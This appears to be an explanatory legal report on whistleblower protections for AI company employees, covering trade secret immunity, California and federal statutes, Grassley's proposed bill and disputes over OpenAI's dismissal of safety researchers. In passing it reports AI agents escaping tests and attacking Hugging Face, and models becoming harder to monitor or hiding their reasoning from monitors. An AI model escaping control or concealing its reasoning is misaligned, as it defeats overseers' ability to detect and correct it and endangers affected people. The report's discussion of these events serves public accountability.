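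**Contract damages** compensate a company for a broken promise. It can be hard to prove how much money a warning cost the company, so some contracts set the sum in advance. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a critical memoir of the company in 2025 despite a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement. Meta, Facebook's owner, later confirmed that the agreement provided for $50,000 per material violation, but said she had not yet had to pay anything.

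The company can also seek **an injunction**, an order to stop speaking. The First Amendment makes American courts reluctant to ban speech in advance, but someone who has promised to stay silent has a weaker claim to its protection. Meta took its dispute with Wynn-Williams to arbitration, as the severance agreement allowed. Within days of publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The order did not bind her publisher, so the book stayed on sale. Arbitration can work this quickly against an employee, whose own retaliation claim can take years.

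A company can bring **a civil trade secret suit** even without a contract. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws let it sue over information that is valuable because it is secret, if it has taken reasonable steps to protect that information. The company can ask for an injunction and damages, and a court can increase the damages if the employee acted wilfully and maliciously. Unpublished training methods would probably qualify as trade secrets. A bare statement that a model failed a safety test is less likely to qualify, but the test results might reveal how the model works. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, under these laws, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI.

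**Prosecution** is rare. Trade secret theft is a federal offence that carries up to ten years in prison, but only if the person intends someone other than the owner to benefit economically and intends or knows that the owner will be harmed. Economic espionage, also a federal offence, carries up to 15 years and applies only if the person intends or knows that a foreign government or its agents will benefit. An employee who only wants to warn the public does not fit either description well, though a prosecutor might disagree if the employee had also sold the documents.

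In the best-known technology prosecution, Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who went on to lead Uber's competing self-driving car programme, pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020. He received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it. How a person obtains information can also lead to charges. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Neither case is a precedent for prosecuting someone who reports a danger they learned about in their ordinary work.

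### Trade secret immunity

The strongest federal limit on these risks is 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*. If a person's only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, it gives them immunity under every federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence, directly or indirectly, to a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official. A person can also include the secret in a court filing under seal, and someone suing over retaliation can use it in the case under similar conditions.

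For the engineer, the immunity depends mainly on whether she is reporting a "suspected violation of law". If she thinks her company has misled investors about its safety tests, she can give the SEC the test results in confidence. But if she thinks only that the model is dangerous, the immunity does not clearly apply, even if she tells the same official the same facts. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code has the same weakness, but under a non-disclosure agreement it exposes her to a lawsuit as well as dismissal.

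The immunity has other gaps:

- It covers liability under trade secret law, and does not mention claims for breach of contract.
- It does not excuse unlawful access to information, so she should not break into a colleague's files to complete her evidence.
- The European AI Office is not a federal, state or local government body in the ordinary American sense, so a secret sent through its whistleblower channel may fall outside the immunity.

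Employers must mention the immunity in any contract governing confidential information, or refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. This rule covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. A company can still sue a person to whom it did not give this notice, but it cannot recover increased damages or legal fees from them under the federal act.

### Limits on the contracts themselves

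California Government Code section 12964.5, which the state expanded in 2022, bars employers from using an exit agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct the person has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause must state this exception. The employer must also tell the person about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do it. OpenAI's seven-day deadline for a decision worth millions of dollars would usually have met that minimum.

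The section allows employers to protect trade secrets, and it does not help someone who wants to criticize conduct that is lawful but dangerous. SB 53's limits on contracts fill part of this gap, but only for covered employees who report catastrophic risks to the recipients the law lists.

The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 makes NDAs and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable only in disputes over sexual assault and sexual harassment, and only if the person agreed to them before the dispute arose. An AI company employee could use it to speak about harassment by a manager, but not about a dangerous model.

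Courts can refuse to enforce a contract when the public policy it would frustrate outweighs the interest in enforcing it. A court would readily refuse to enforce a contract that forbids someone to report a crime to the police. A leak to a newspaper about a lawful product is much harder to defend on this ground, because no statute establishes that the public's interest should prevail.

The legal risk also depends on how much material a whistleblower takes. Mary Cafasso, who worked for the defence technology company General Dynamics C4 Systems, copied nearly 11 gigabytes of its data before suing it under the False Claims Act. The company sued her for breaching her confidentiality agreement and won. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, saw some merit in a public policy exception for whistleblowers but did not decide whether to adopt one. It held that such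 an exception would not have protected Cafasso, because she had copied far more than her claim could reasonably require. An engineer who gives a regulator only the test reports that support her warning would be in a much better position than one who downloads the whole research archive.

Stephen Kohn, who represents the OpenAI whistleblowers, is more hopeful. He says that about 45 states have public-policy exceptions that should protect an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe, according to Whistleblower Network News. But those exceptions mainly cover dismissal rather than breach of contract, and most states limit them to policies found in existing law.

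### How the risk changes with the recipient

Outside evaluators are the hardest recipients to classify. They test models or investigate incidents with a company's permission, so an employee's job may require sharing confidential information with them. But evaluators are not government officials, and trade secret immunity does not cover what an employee tells them.

The employee is therefore safe only within what the company has permitted, and the two may disagree about what that covers. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, was its technical contact for an investigation by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, while OpenAI said all three had violated policies more than once. Written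 permission that names the evaluator and the subjects the employee may discuss would reduce this risk. Such permission will matter more as companies give evaluators more access, which Altman promised in September.

The table assumes that the engineer still works in San Francisco and shares confidential test results. If she shared only public information, she would face little risk from a trade secret suit, no matter whom she told, but she could still lose her job.

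| Recipient | If she reasonably suspects a violation of law | If the danger breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Low. The information stays inside the company, and section 1102.5 protects her job. | Little risk of a lawsuit. She could lose her job unless SB 53 covers her. |
| A regulator | Low if she reports in confidence. She has trade secret immunity, and several laws may protect her job. | Moderate to high. Immunity may not apply. SB 53 helps if she is a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority. |
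| Congress | Low to moderate. Immunity probably applies, but protection for her job depends on the subject and the company. | High. Neither immunity nor SB 53 clearly applies. |
| Her own lawyer | Very low. Immunity applies, and the lawyer must keep her information confidential. | Low. Immunity is less certain, but the company is unlikely to find out. |
| An outside evaluator | Low within the company's written permission, high beyond it. | The same. |
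| A journalist | High. She has no immunity, and none of the American whistleblower laws discussed here protects the conversation. Anonymity may help. | High, for the same reasons, with a weaker public policy defence. |
| The public | Very high. The company knows who spoke, and the secret is lost for good. | Very high, with a weaker public policy defence. |

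## What has happened to AI company employees who raised concerns?

Since 2024, OpenAI has dismissed at least five people who had raised concerns about safety, security or a planned product. OpenAI denies that it dismissed any of them over these concerns, and all five dispute its explanation. No court is publicly known to have ruled on these disputes. Many other AI workers, including hundreds at OpenAI, have criticized their employers and kept their jobs.

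### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after an outsider hacked OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express.

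OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and fellow researcher Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear at the time what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

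In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him that it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the security memo. He had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. The blogger thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. In July 2024, OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

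Later events support his view that OpenAI's security was weak. Five people told Reuters that staff had warned about it for years, and in July 2026 outside security researchers broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. These events don't show why the company dismissed him, because he could have been right about its security and still have broken a confidentiality rule.

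If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal. He would still have had a weak retaliation claim, because poor defences against foreign spies are dangerous but not clearly illegal, and SB 53 did not yet exist.

### An executive who opposed a product, January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led the team that writes the rules for using its products. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations. OpenAI told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The evidence behind the allegation is not public.

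Even if she had lost her job over her objections, SB 53 would probably not have protected her, because the harm a chatbot's erotic conversations might do falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. To be protected, she would have needed to suspect a violation of some other law.

### Three safety researchers, October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He was also the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was involved in that investigation too, and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

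On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI then began looking for the source of the leak. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff called in three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

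Balesni said the investigators suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the attack. The security staff saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, on October 1.

The researchers say they never received a written explanation. The table lists the reasons they say they heard, along with their answers. It draws on the Journal's investigation, the researchers' posts on X and the letter they sent to OpenAI's safety committees (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

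| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way and used an unapproved channel | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets before sharing a proposal |
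| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

In a public statement on October 9, which Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

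OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled. It told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's inbox in itself. That second statement is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she heard, unless OpenAI objected to something she did with an email. Wang says she did not share the email's contents with anyone.

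Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Its investigation began with a real leak, and it questioned other people it is not known to have dismissed. The company could also have legal and ethical reasons for not publishing the details, which *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) acknowledges despite being generally sceptical of the company.

The timing and the lack of written reasons favour the researchers, who had all publicly expressed alarm about AI a few weeks earlier. All three deny giving The Information its story, and Greenblatt denies giving it any confidential information. Neither side can now produce the disappearing messages, which makes the dispute harder to resolve. Korbak plausibly calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but an employer looking for a leak would understandably find it suspicious.

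On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and gave it until November 13 to answer. By early December, OpenAI was not known to have answered publicly in detail, and the three researchers were not known to have sued.

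### Would the law have protected the three researchers?

The answer depends on which of their actions led to the dismissals. The table assumes that they worked in California.

| Action | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models | Protected if they reasonably believed this created a catastrophic danger or broke SB 53 | Protected if they reasonably suspected a violation of law | Not protected |
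| Talking to METR or Greenblatt | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Criticizing OpenAI on social media | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

None of these laws names outside evaluators as recipients. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because of how he communicated with METR, he has no claim under them, even if he acted in good faith and everything he said was about safety.

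Korbak gives a different reason for his dismissal. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he had been warning for months about the loss of monitoring and believed OpenAI fired him for it. Those warnings could be protected. All three researchers probably count as covered employees, because their jobs involved assessing or managing the risk that a model escapes control.

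They would also have to show they were reporting a specific and substantial danger. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and a warning about a known defect in particular models comes close to what the law describes. Balesni's proposal that the whole industry avoid certain designs looks more like a policy recommendation. OpenAI could call both ordinary research debate, which it says happens there every day.

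If a court found that a researcher's warning was protected and had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. It would probably have to reveal what the researchers had mishandled and how it had treated other staff who used Signal or opened the wrong email. If it had only reprimanded those staff, its defence would be much weaker. But SB 53 does not ban forced arbitration, so if the researchers signed arbitration clauses, the public might never see the evidence.

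Dodd-Frank would protect them only if they had told the SEC about a possible securities violation before OpenAI fired them, and nothing public suggests that they had. While they still worked at OpenAI, they could have gone to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. SB 53 names the attorney general as a recipient of reports, so an employee who gave his office evidence of a catastrophic danger would have had a much stronger claim to protection than one who gave the same evidence to METR.

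Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it has been transparent about the problem and that every major AI lab has faced it. The allegations are untested, but they and other states' lawsuits could help future whistleblowers show that they reasonably suspected a violation. They help the three researchers less, because a court would look at what the researchers had reason to believe before they were dismissed.

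### Warnings that executives did not act on

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The letter does not allege that OpenAI punished the two employees for this warning.

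OpenAI later ran its new monitoring system on a replay of the attack, and the system flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the employees were right about what better monitoring could do. But a replay is an easier test than live monitoring because the company already knew what had gone wrong.

Protection from retaliation would not have made the executives listen, but it might have made the employees more willing to take their warning to the attorney general. Even then, Bonta's office would have had to understand the technical problem and find a legal basis for acting before anyone was harmed.

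### Staff who criticized their employers and kept their jobs

*AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reported that about a thousand workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition in July 2026. The petition, Pacing the Frontier, asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. It later had nearly 1,400 signatures, which Wang guessed was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies.

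The signatories included 394 OpenAI employees, and no mass dismissal followed. In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the idea of pacing. That is good evidence that OpenAI does not dismiss people just for wanting AI development to slow down.

Individual employees have also criticized their employers. On September 10 Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. According to an AFP report in The Standard, Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both lost their jobs three weeks later. OpenAI did not dismiss them immediately, but that does not rule out the posts as a factor in its later decision.

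A company can tolerate public criticism and still react strongly when it suspects staff of sharing information. Opinions are of no use to competitors, but the design of an unreleased model could be worth billions of dollars. People who sign a petition are also safer in large numbers, because dismissing 394 people would damage OpenAI far more than dismissing three. An employee who wants to warn the public about a particular flaw has neither protection, because they would have to reveal confidential details and are usually one of the few people who know them.

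The petition shows that many staff are worried about AI, but it gives little evidence of whether they know about their companies' reporting channels or trust them. Korbak says former colleagues have become afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Employees who contact a dismissed colleague may be more worried than others, so Korbak's account is weak evidence about OpenAI's staff as a whole.

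### Resignations and cases at other companies

Some people resign to speak more freely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". According to the Journal, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him days earlier. His warning drew lawmakers' attention, although it was based more on his own judgement of the danger than on company secrets.

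The best-known case at Google is that of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compares her case with the later disputes at OpenAI.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, took internal documents to the SEC in 2021 and argued that the company had misled investors about the harm its social networks caused. She also gave documents to The Wall Street Journal. Her case mostly concerned social media, but like her, AI company employees can present a danger to the public as a possible securities violation and so bring it within Dodd-Frank.

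### What the companies' own policies promise

OpenAI publishes its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic and xAI had not published theirs when the Future of Life Institute surveyed them in 2025, so outsiders could not check who was allowed to report or to whom. SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

Sarbanes-Oxley also requires companies listed on a US stock exchange, including Meta and Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet, to let employees complain anonymously to the board's audit committee about accounting and auditing. A company could meet this requirement without offering any channel for warnings about a dangerous model.

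The main weakness of a voluntary policy is enforcement, because the company that made the promise usually also investigates whether it was broken. In the October dispute, OpenAI itself said that the dismissals were not about raising concerns. The three researchers had no independent body inside the company to appeal to, and they wrote to its safety committees only after they had left.

Their letter asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Employees need this guidance because Altman promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. A company can do both without contradiction if it allows some ways of sharing information and forbids others,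 but it then has to tell staff which are allowed. The researchers say the policies were changing while they worked.

Anthropic has since made clearer what its employees can share outside the company. In October 2026 it announced that METR's staff would have access to its offices, hardware and internal systems. It told employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic employee can therefore discuss a failed safety test with METR, but should ask before explaining the model's design.

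OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see some internal material and talk to relevant researchers. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that they have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers criticized the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

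The agreement with Apollo, which will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, also limits what Apollo can publish about an employee's warning. Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a failed test and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo cannot publish the claim without other evidence, but it can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm information and explain how this limits its conclusions.

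## Why is there no federal law for AI employees, and what has been proposed?

Senator Grassley introduced a bill to protect employees like the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed more than 16 months later. The bill has sponsors in both parties and mostly reuses rules Congress has already enacted for other industries, but it has not passed.

There are four common explanations for the lack of a federal law: Congress tends to act only after a disaster, it usually protects whistleblowers as part of a wider set of safety rules, AI companies hold sensitive secrets, and AI bills get stuck in a dispute over state law. Nuclear power and aviation are useful tests of these explanations because both are dangerous, highly technical, and covered by whistleblower statutes. Smulison notes in *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, that an employee who discovers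 a dangerous AI system has no equally clear protection.

### Does Congress wait for a disaster?

Finance fits this explanation well, since Sarbanes-Oxley followed Enron and Dodd-Frank followed the 2008 crisis. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks Congress is repeating the mistake it made with social media by waiting for documented harm.

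Aviation mostly fits this pattern too. Congress protected airline workers in April 2000, two months after an Alaska Airlines crash killed 88 people, although the wider aviation bill was already before Congress. The statute covered airlines and their contractors but did not name the companies that design and build aircraft. Congress added those companies in December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people.

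Nuclear power is an exception to this pattern. Congress protected nuclear whistleblowers in November 1978, almost five months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power. There had been frightening incidents, including a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, but no reactor disaster had harmed the public.

Congress can therefore act after a scare, without waiting for a disaster, and there have been several AI scares. Lawmakers introduced or announced a series of AI bills after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but none had become law by early December. The lack of a disaster may have made AI legislation less urgent, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

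### Protection usually comes with safety rules

The nuclear and aviation statutes both depend on a large body of safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor and sets detailed conditions for running it. An engineer who finds a weak pipe or a faulty alarm can nearly always connect the problem to one of those conditions, so a law that protects reports of violations also protects most warnings about danger. The commission can also penalize a plant operator for retaliating. Airline mechanics are in a similar position because the Federal Aviation Administration regulates how they inspect and repair aircraft.

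No federal agency has comparable rules for AI models. In June 2026, President Trump asked frontier developers to voluntarily submit models for government review before release (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress copied the nuclear statute for AI, employees would have few violations to report.

The best of the four explanations is that Congress has passed no general AI safety law to which it could add a whistleblower section. Modern public safety laws all include whistleblower protection, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*.

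But Congress can protect AI employees without writing safety rules first. The federal contractor statute already protects contractors' employees who report dangers in any industry, and railway workers are protected when they report a hazardous condition in good faith. Grassley's bill takes the same approach.

### Trade secrets and national security

AI companies have real secrets to protect. A detailed report about a dangerous model could help a competitor copy it or an attacker misuse it. OpenAI cites national security as a reason for its confidentiality rules.

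The nuclear industry has even more sensitive secrets. Since 1992, its whistleblower statute has covered many contractors of the Energy Department, which runs the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The statute protects those workers when they raise safety concerns through channels such as their employer and the government, but it does not let them publish classified designs.

Secrecy therefore affects who may receive a report, but it is a poor reason to have no law. Congress can also exclude particular subjects, as the contractor statute does for work connected with intelligence agencies. National security is also a reason to protect AI employees, because they may be the first to notice that a foreign government could steal a model.

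### The dispute over state law

Many AI companies and their allies in Washington want a single federal standard that would override, or "preempt", state AI laws. Opponents fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with weak federal ones or with nothing.

This dispute has affected nearly every broad AI proposal. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, which drew objections from both parties, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would have required developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions and barred states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall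 out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

A federal whistleblower law can leave state law in place. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant, had reported radioactive contamination. Her employer argued that the federal nuclear whistleblower statute prevented her from also suing under state law, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *English v. General Electric* (1990).

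Grassley's bill contains no clause that overrides state law, but the dispute over such clauses still affects it, because a small bill often has to be attached to a larger one to pass, and the larger AI bills stall. Whistleblower protection can also become a bargaining chip. In late 2025, more than a dozen members of the whistleblower community told Congress not to accept federal protection in exchange for overriding state AI laws, according to MacKenzie in *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*. Their caution makes sense for an employee in New York, who can already report a danger under section 740.

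### Who and what Grassley's bill would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply to any business that pays them, regardless of the business's revenue, its computing power or whether it develops AI. Both an engineer at OpenAI and a nurse who warns that a hospital's diagnostic software misses infections could use it.

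The bill protects reports about two subjects. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo, which warned that China could infiltrate OpenAI, closely fits this definition. A model that escapes from a test may not qualify, because the definition concerns a person acquiring the technology.

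An "AI violation" can be a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. The second part of this definition would protect some warnings about conduct that breaks no law.

The wording about failing to respond is the bill's most serious drafting problem. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from two groups that support the bill, argues that whistleblowers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. An employer could claim that almost any response, however superficial, was appropriate.

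The analysis somewhat overstates the burden of proof. The bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, so an employee could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. An employee's first warning is harder to protect. When the San Francisco engineer in the earlier example tells her manager that a model can escape, the company has had no chance to respond, so she can hardly believe that it has failed to. She has a much stronger claim to protection when she writes to a federal agency after her manager refuses to delay the release.

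Under the bill, an employee could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill does not require the agency to be federal, so a court might accept a report to a state agency. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, so the bill would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, although it might have protected his warnings to managers.

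### What counts as a "substantial and specific danger"

Congress first used this phrase in 1978 to protect federal employees. A Senate committee explained it with two examples. An Environmental Protection Agency employee's complaint that the agency was not doing enough for the environment would be too general, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer's warning that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would qualify.

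The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police. In 2003 she told *The Washington Post* that her force was short of officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers were on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that then heard most such cases, set out what to consider:

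- how likely the harm is
- how soon it may happen
- how serious it would be

The first two help show whether a danger is specific, and the last helps show whether it is substantial. In 2011 the board that hears federal employees' appeals ordered the department to give Chambers her job back. Her case concerned ordinary risks such as traffic accidents, which supports the view of Sayidali and colleagues that a danger does not have to be catastrophic to meet the standard.

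The standard excludes speculative warnings, even about serious harms. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the same court ruled against a prison psychologist who had complained about a camp's arrangements for watching suicidal inmates, because it thought the danger was too speculative.

The San Francisco engineer would do well under these tests because she has reproduced the escape, the release is three weeks away, and she can say which computers the model could reach. Mikita Balesni's public statement that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans would do badly, since it was not about a particular model, failure or date. An employee who fears such an outcome would be safer reporting a specific step towards it, such as a model learning to hide its reasoning from monitors.

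It is harder to predict how judges would assess likelihood. Chambers could cite accident figures and staffing recommendations, but an AI company may be the first to see a danger, and experts may disagree about whether a test result would hold in the real world. The reasonable belief test would help an employee in such a case.

### Remedies, deadlines and contracts

Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill uses the aviation statute's complaint procedure. Its double back pay and six-year time limit for lawsuits come from Dodd-Frank.

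| | Grassley's AI bill | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the employer fails to respond appropriately | No | No |
| Protection for reporting only to a manager | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent contractors | Expressly included | Not expressly included | Not expressly included |
| First step | Complaint to the Labor Department | Complaint to the Labor Department | Lawsuit in federal court |
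| Time limit for the first step | Apparently 90 days, from the aviation statute | 180 days | Six years by default |
| Contributing-factor test | At the Labor Department; not mentioned for court | Both | Not mentioned |
| Back pay | Double | Actual loss | Double |
| Forced arbitration | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Rule against contracts that impede reports | None | None | Rule 21F-17 |
| Awards | No | No | Yes |

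The bill gives employees six years to sue, but they can go to court only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department and waiting 180 days without a final decision. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, but it adopts the aviation procedure, which allows 90 days. On a plain reading, an engineer fired on March 1 would lose the right to sue if she didn't file her complaint by May 30.

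The bill has a similar gap in its rules on proof. It applies the aviation statute's burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department but does not mention them for lawsuits, while Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies them to both. Adding one sentence to the bill would fix each problem. Without that change, a court might still fill the gap in the employee's favour, but Trevor Murray's 14-year dispute with UBS shows how much time the parties can spend arguing about one test of causation.

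The bill would prevent employees from waiving their rights by contract. Unlike SB 53, it would also prevent a company from forcing a retaliation claim into arbitration. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, as well as double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal fees.

The bill's effect on non-disclosure agreements is less certain. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as stopping a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected report. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and it does not extend the trade secret immunity described earlier, which covers reports of suspected violations of law. If an employee sent confidential test results to a senator about a danger that broke no law, the company could still argue that the disclosure was itself unlawful. Congress could remove that doubt by extending the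 immunity to every report the bill protects.

### The bill's path through Congress

Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460. Grassley argued in June 2025 for passing the law "before it's too late", as Schweller (2025) reported in *Senator*.

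The bill, S. 1792, went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Grassley, its sponsor, chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on it. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the committee that received it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed the referral as the latest action.

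In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so it is useful for passing measures that might never get a vote of their own. The previous year's version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They also praised the amendment for covering contractors, though the original bill already does.

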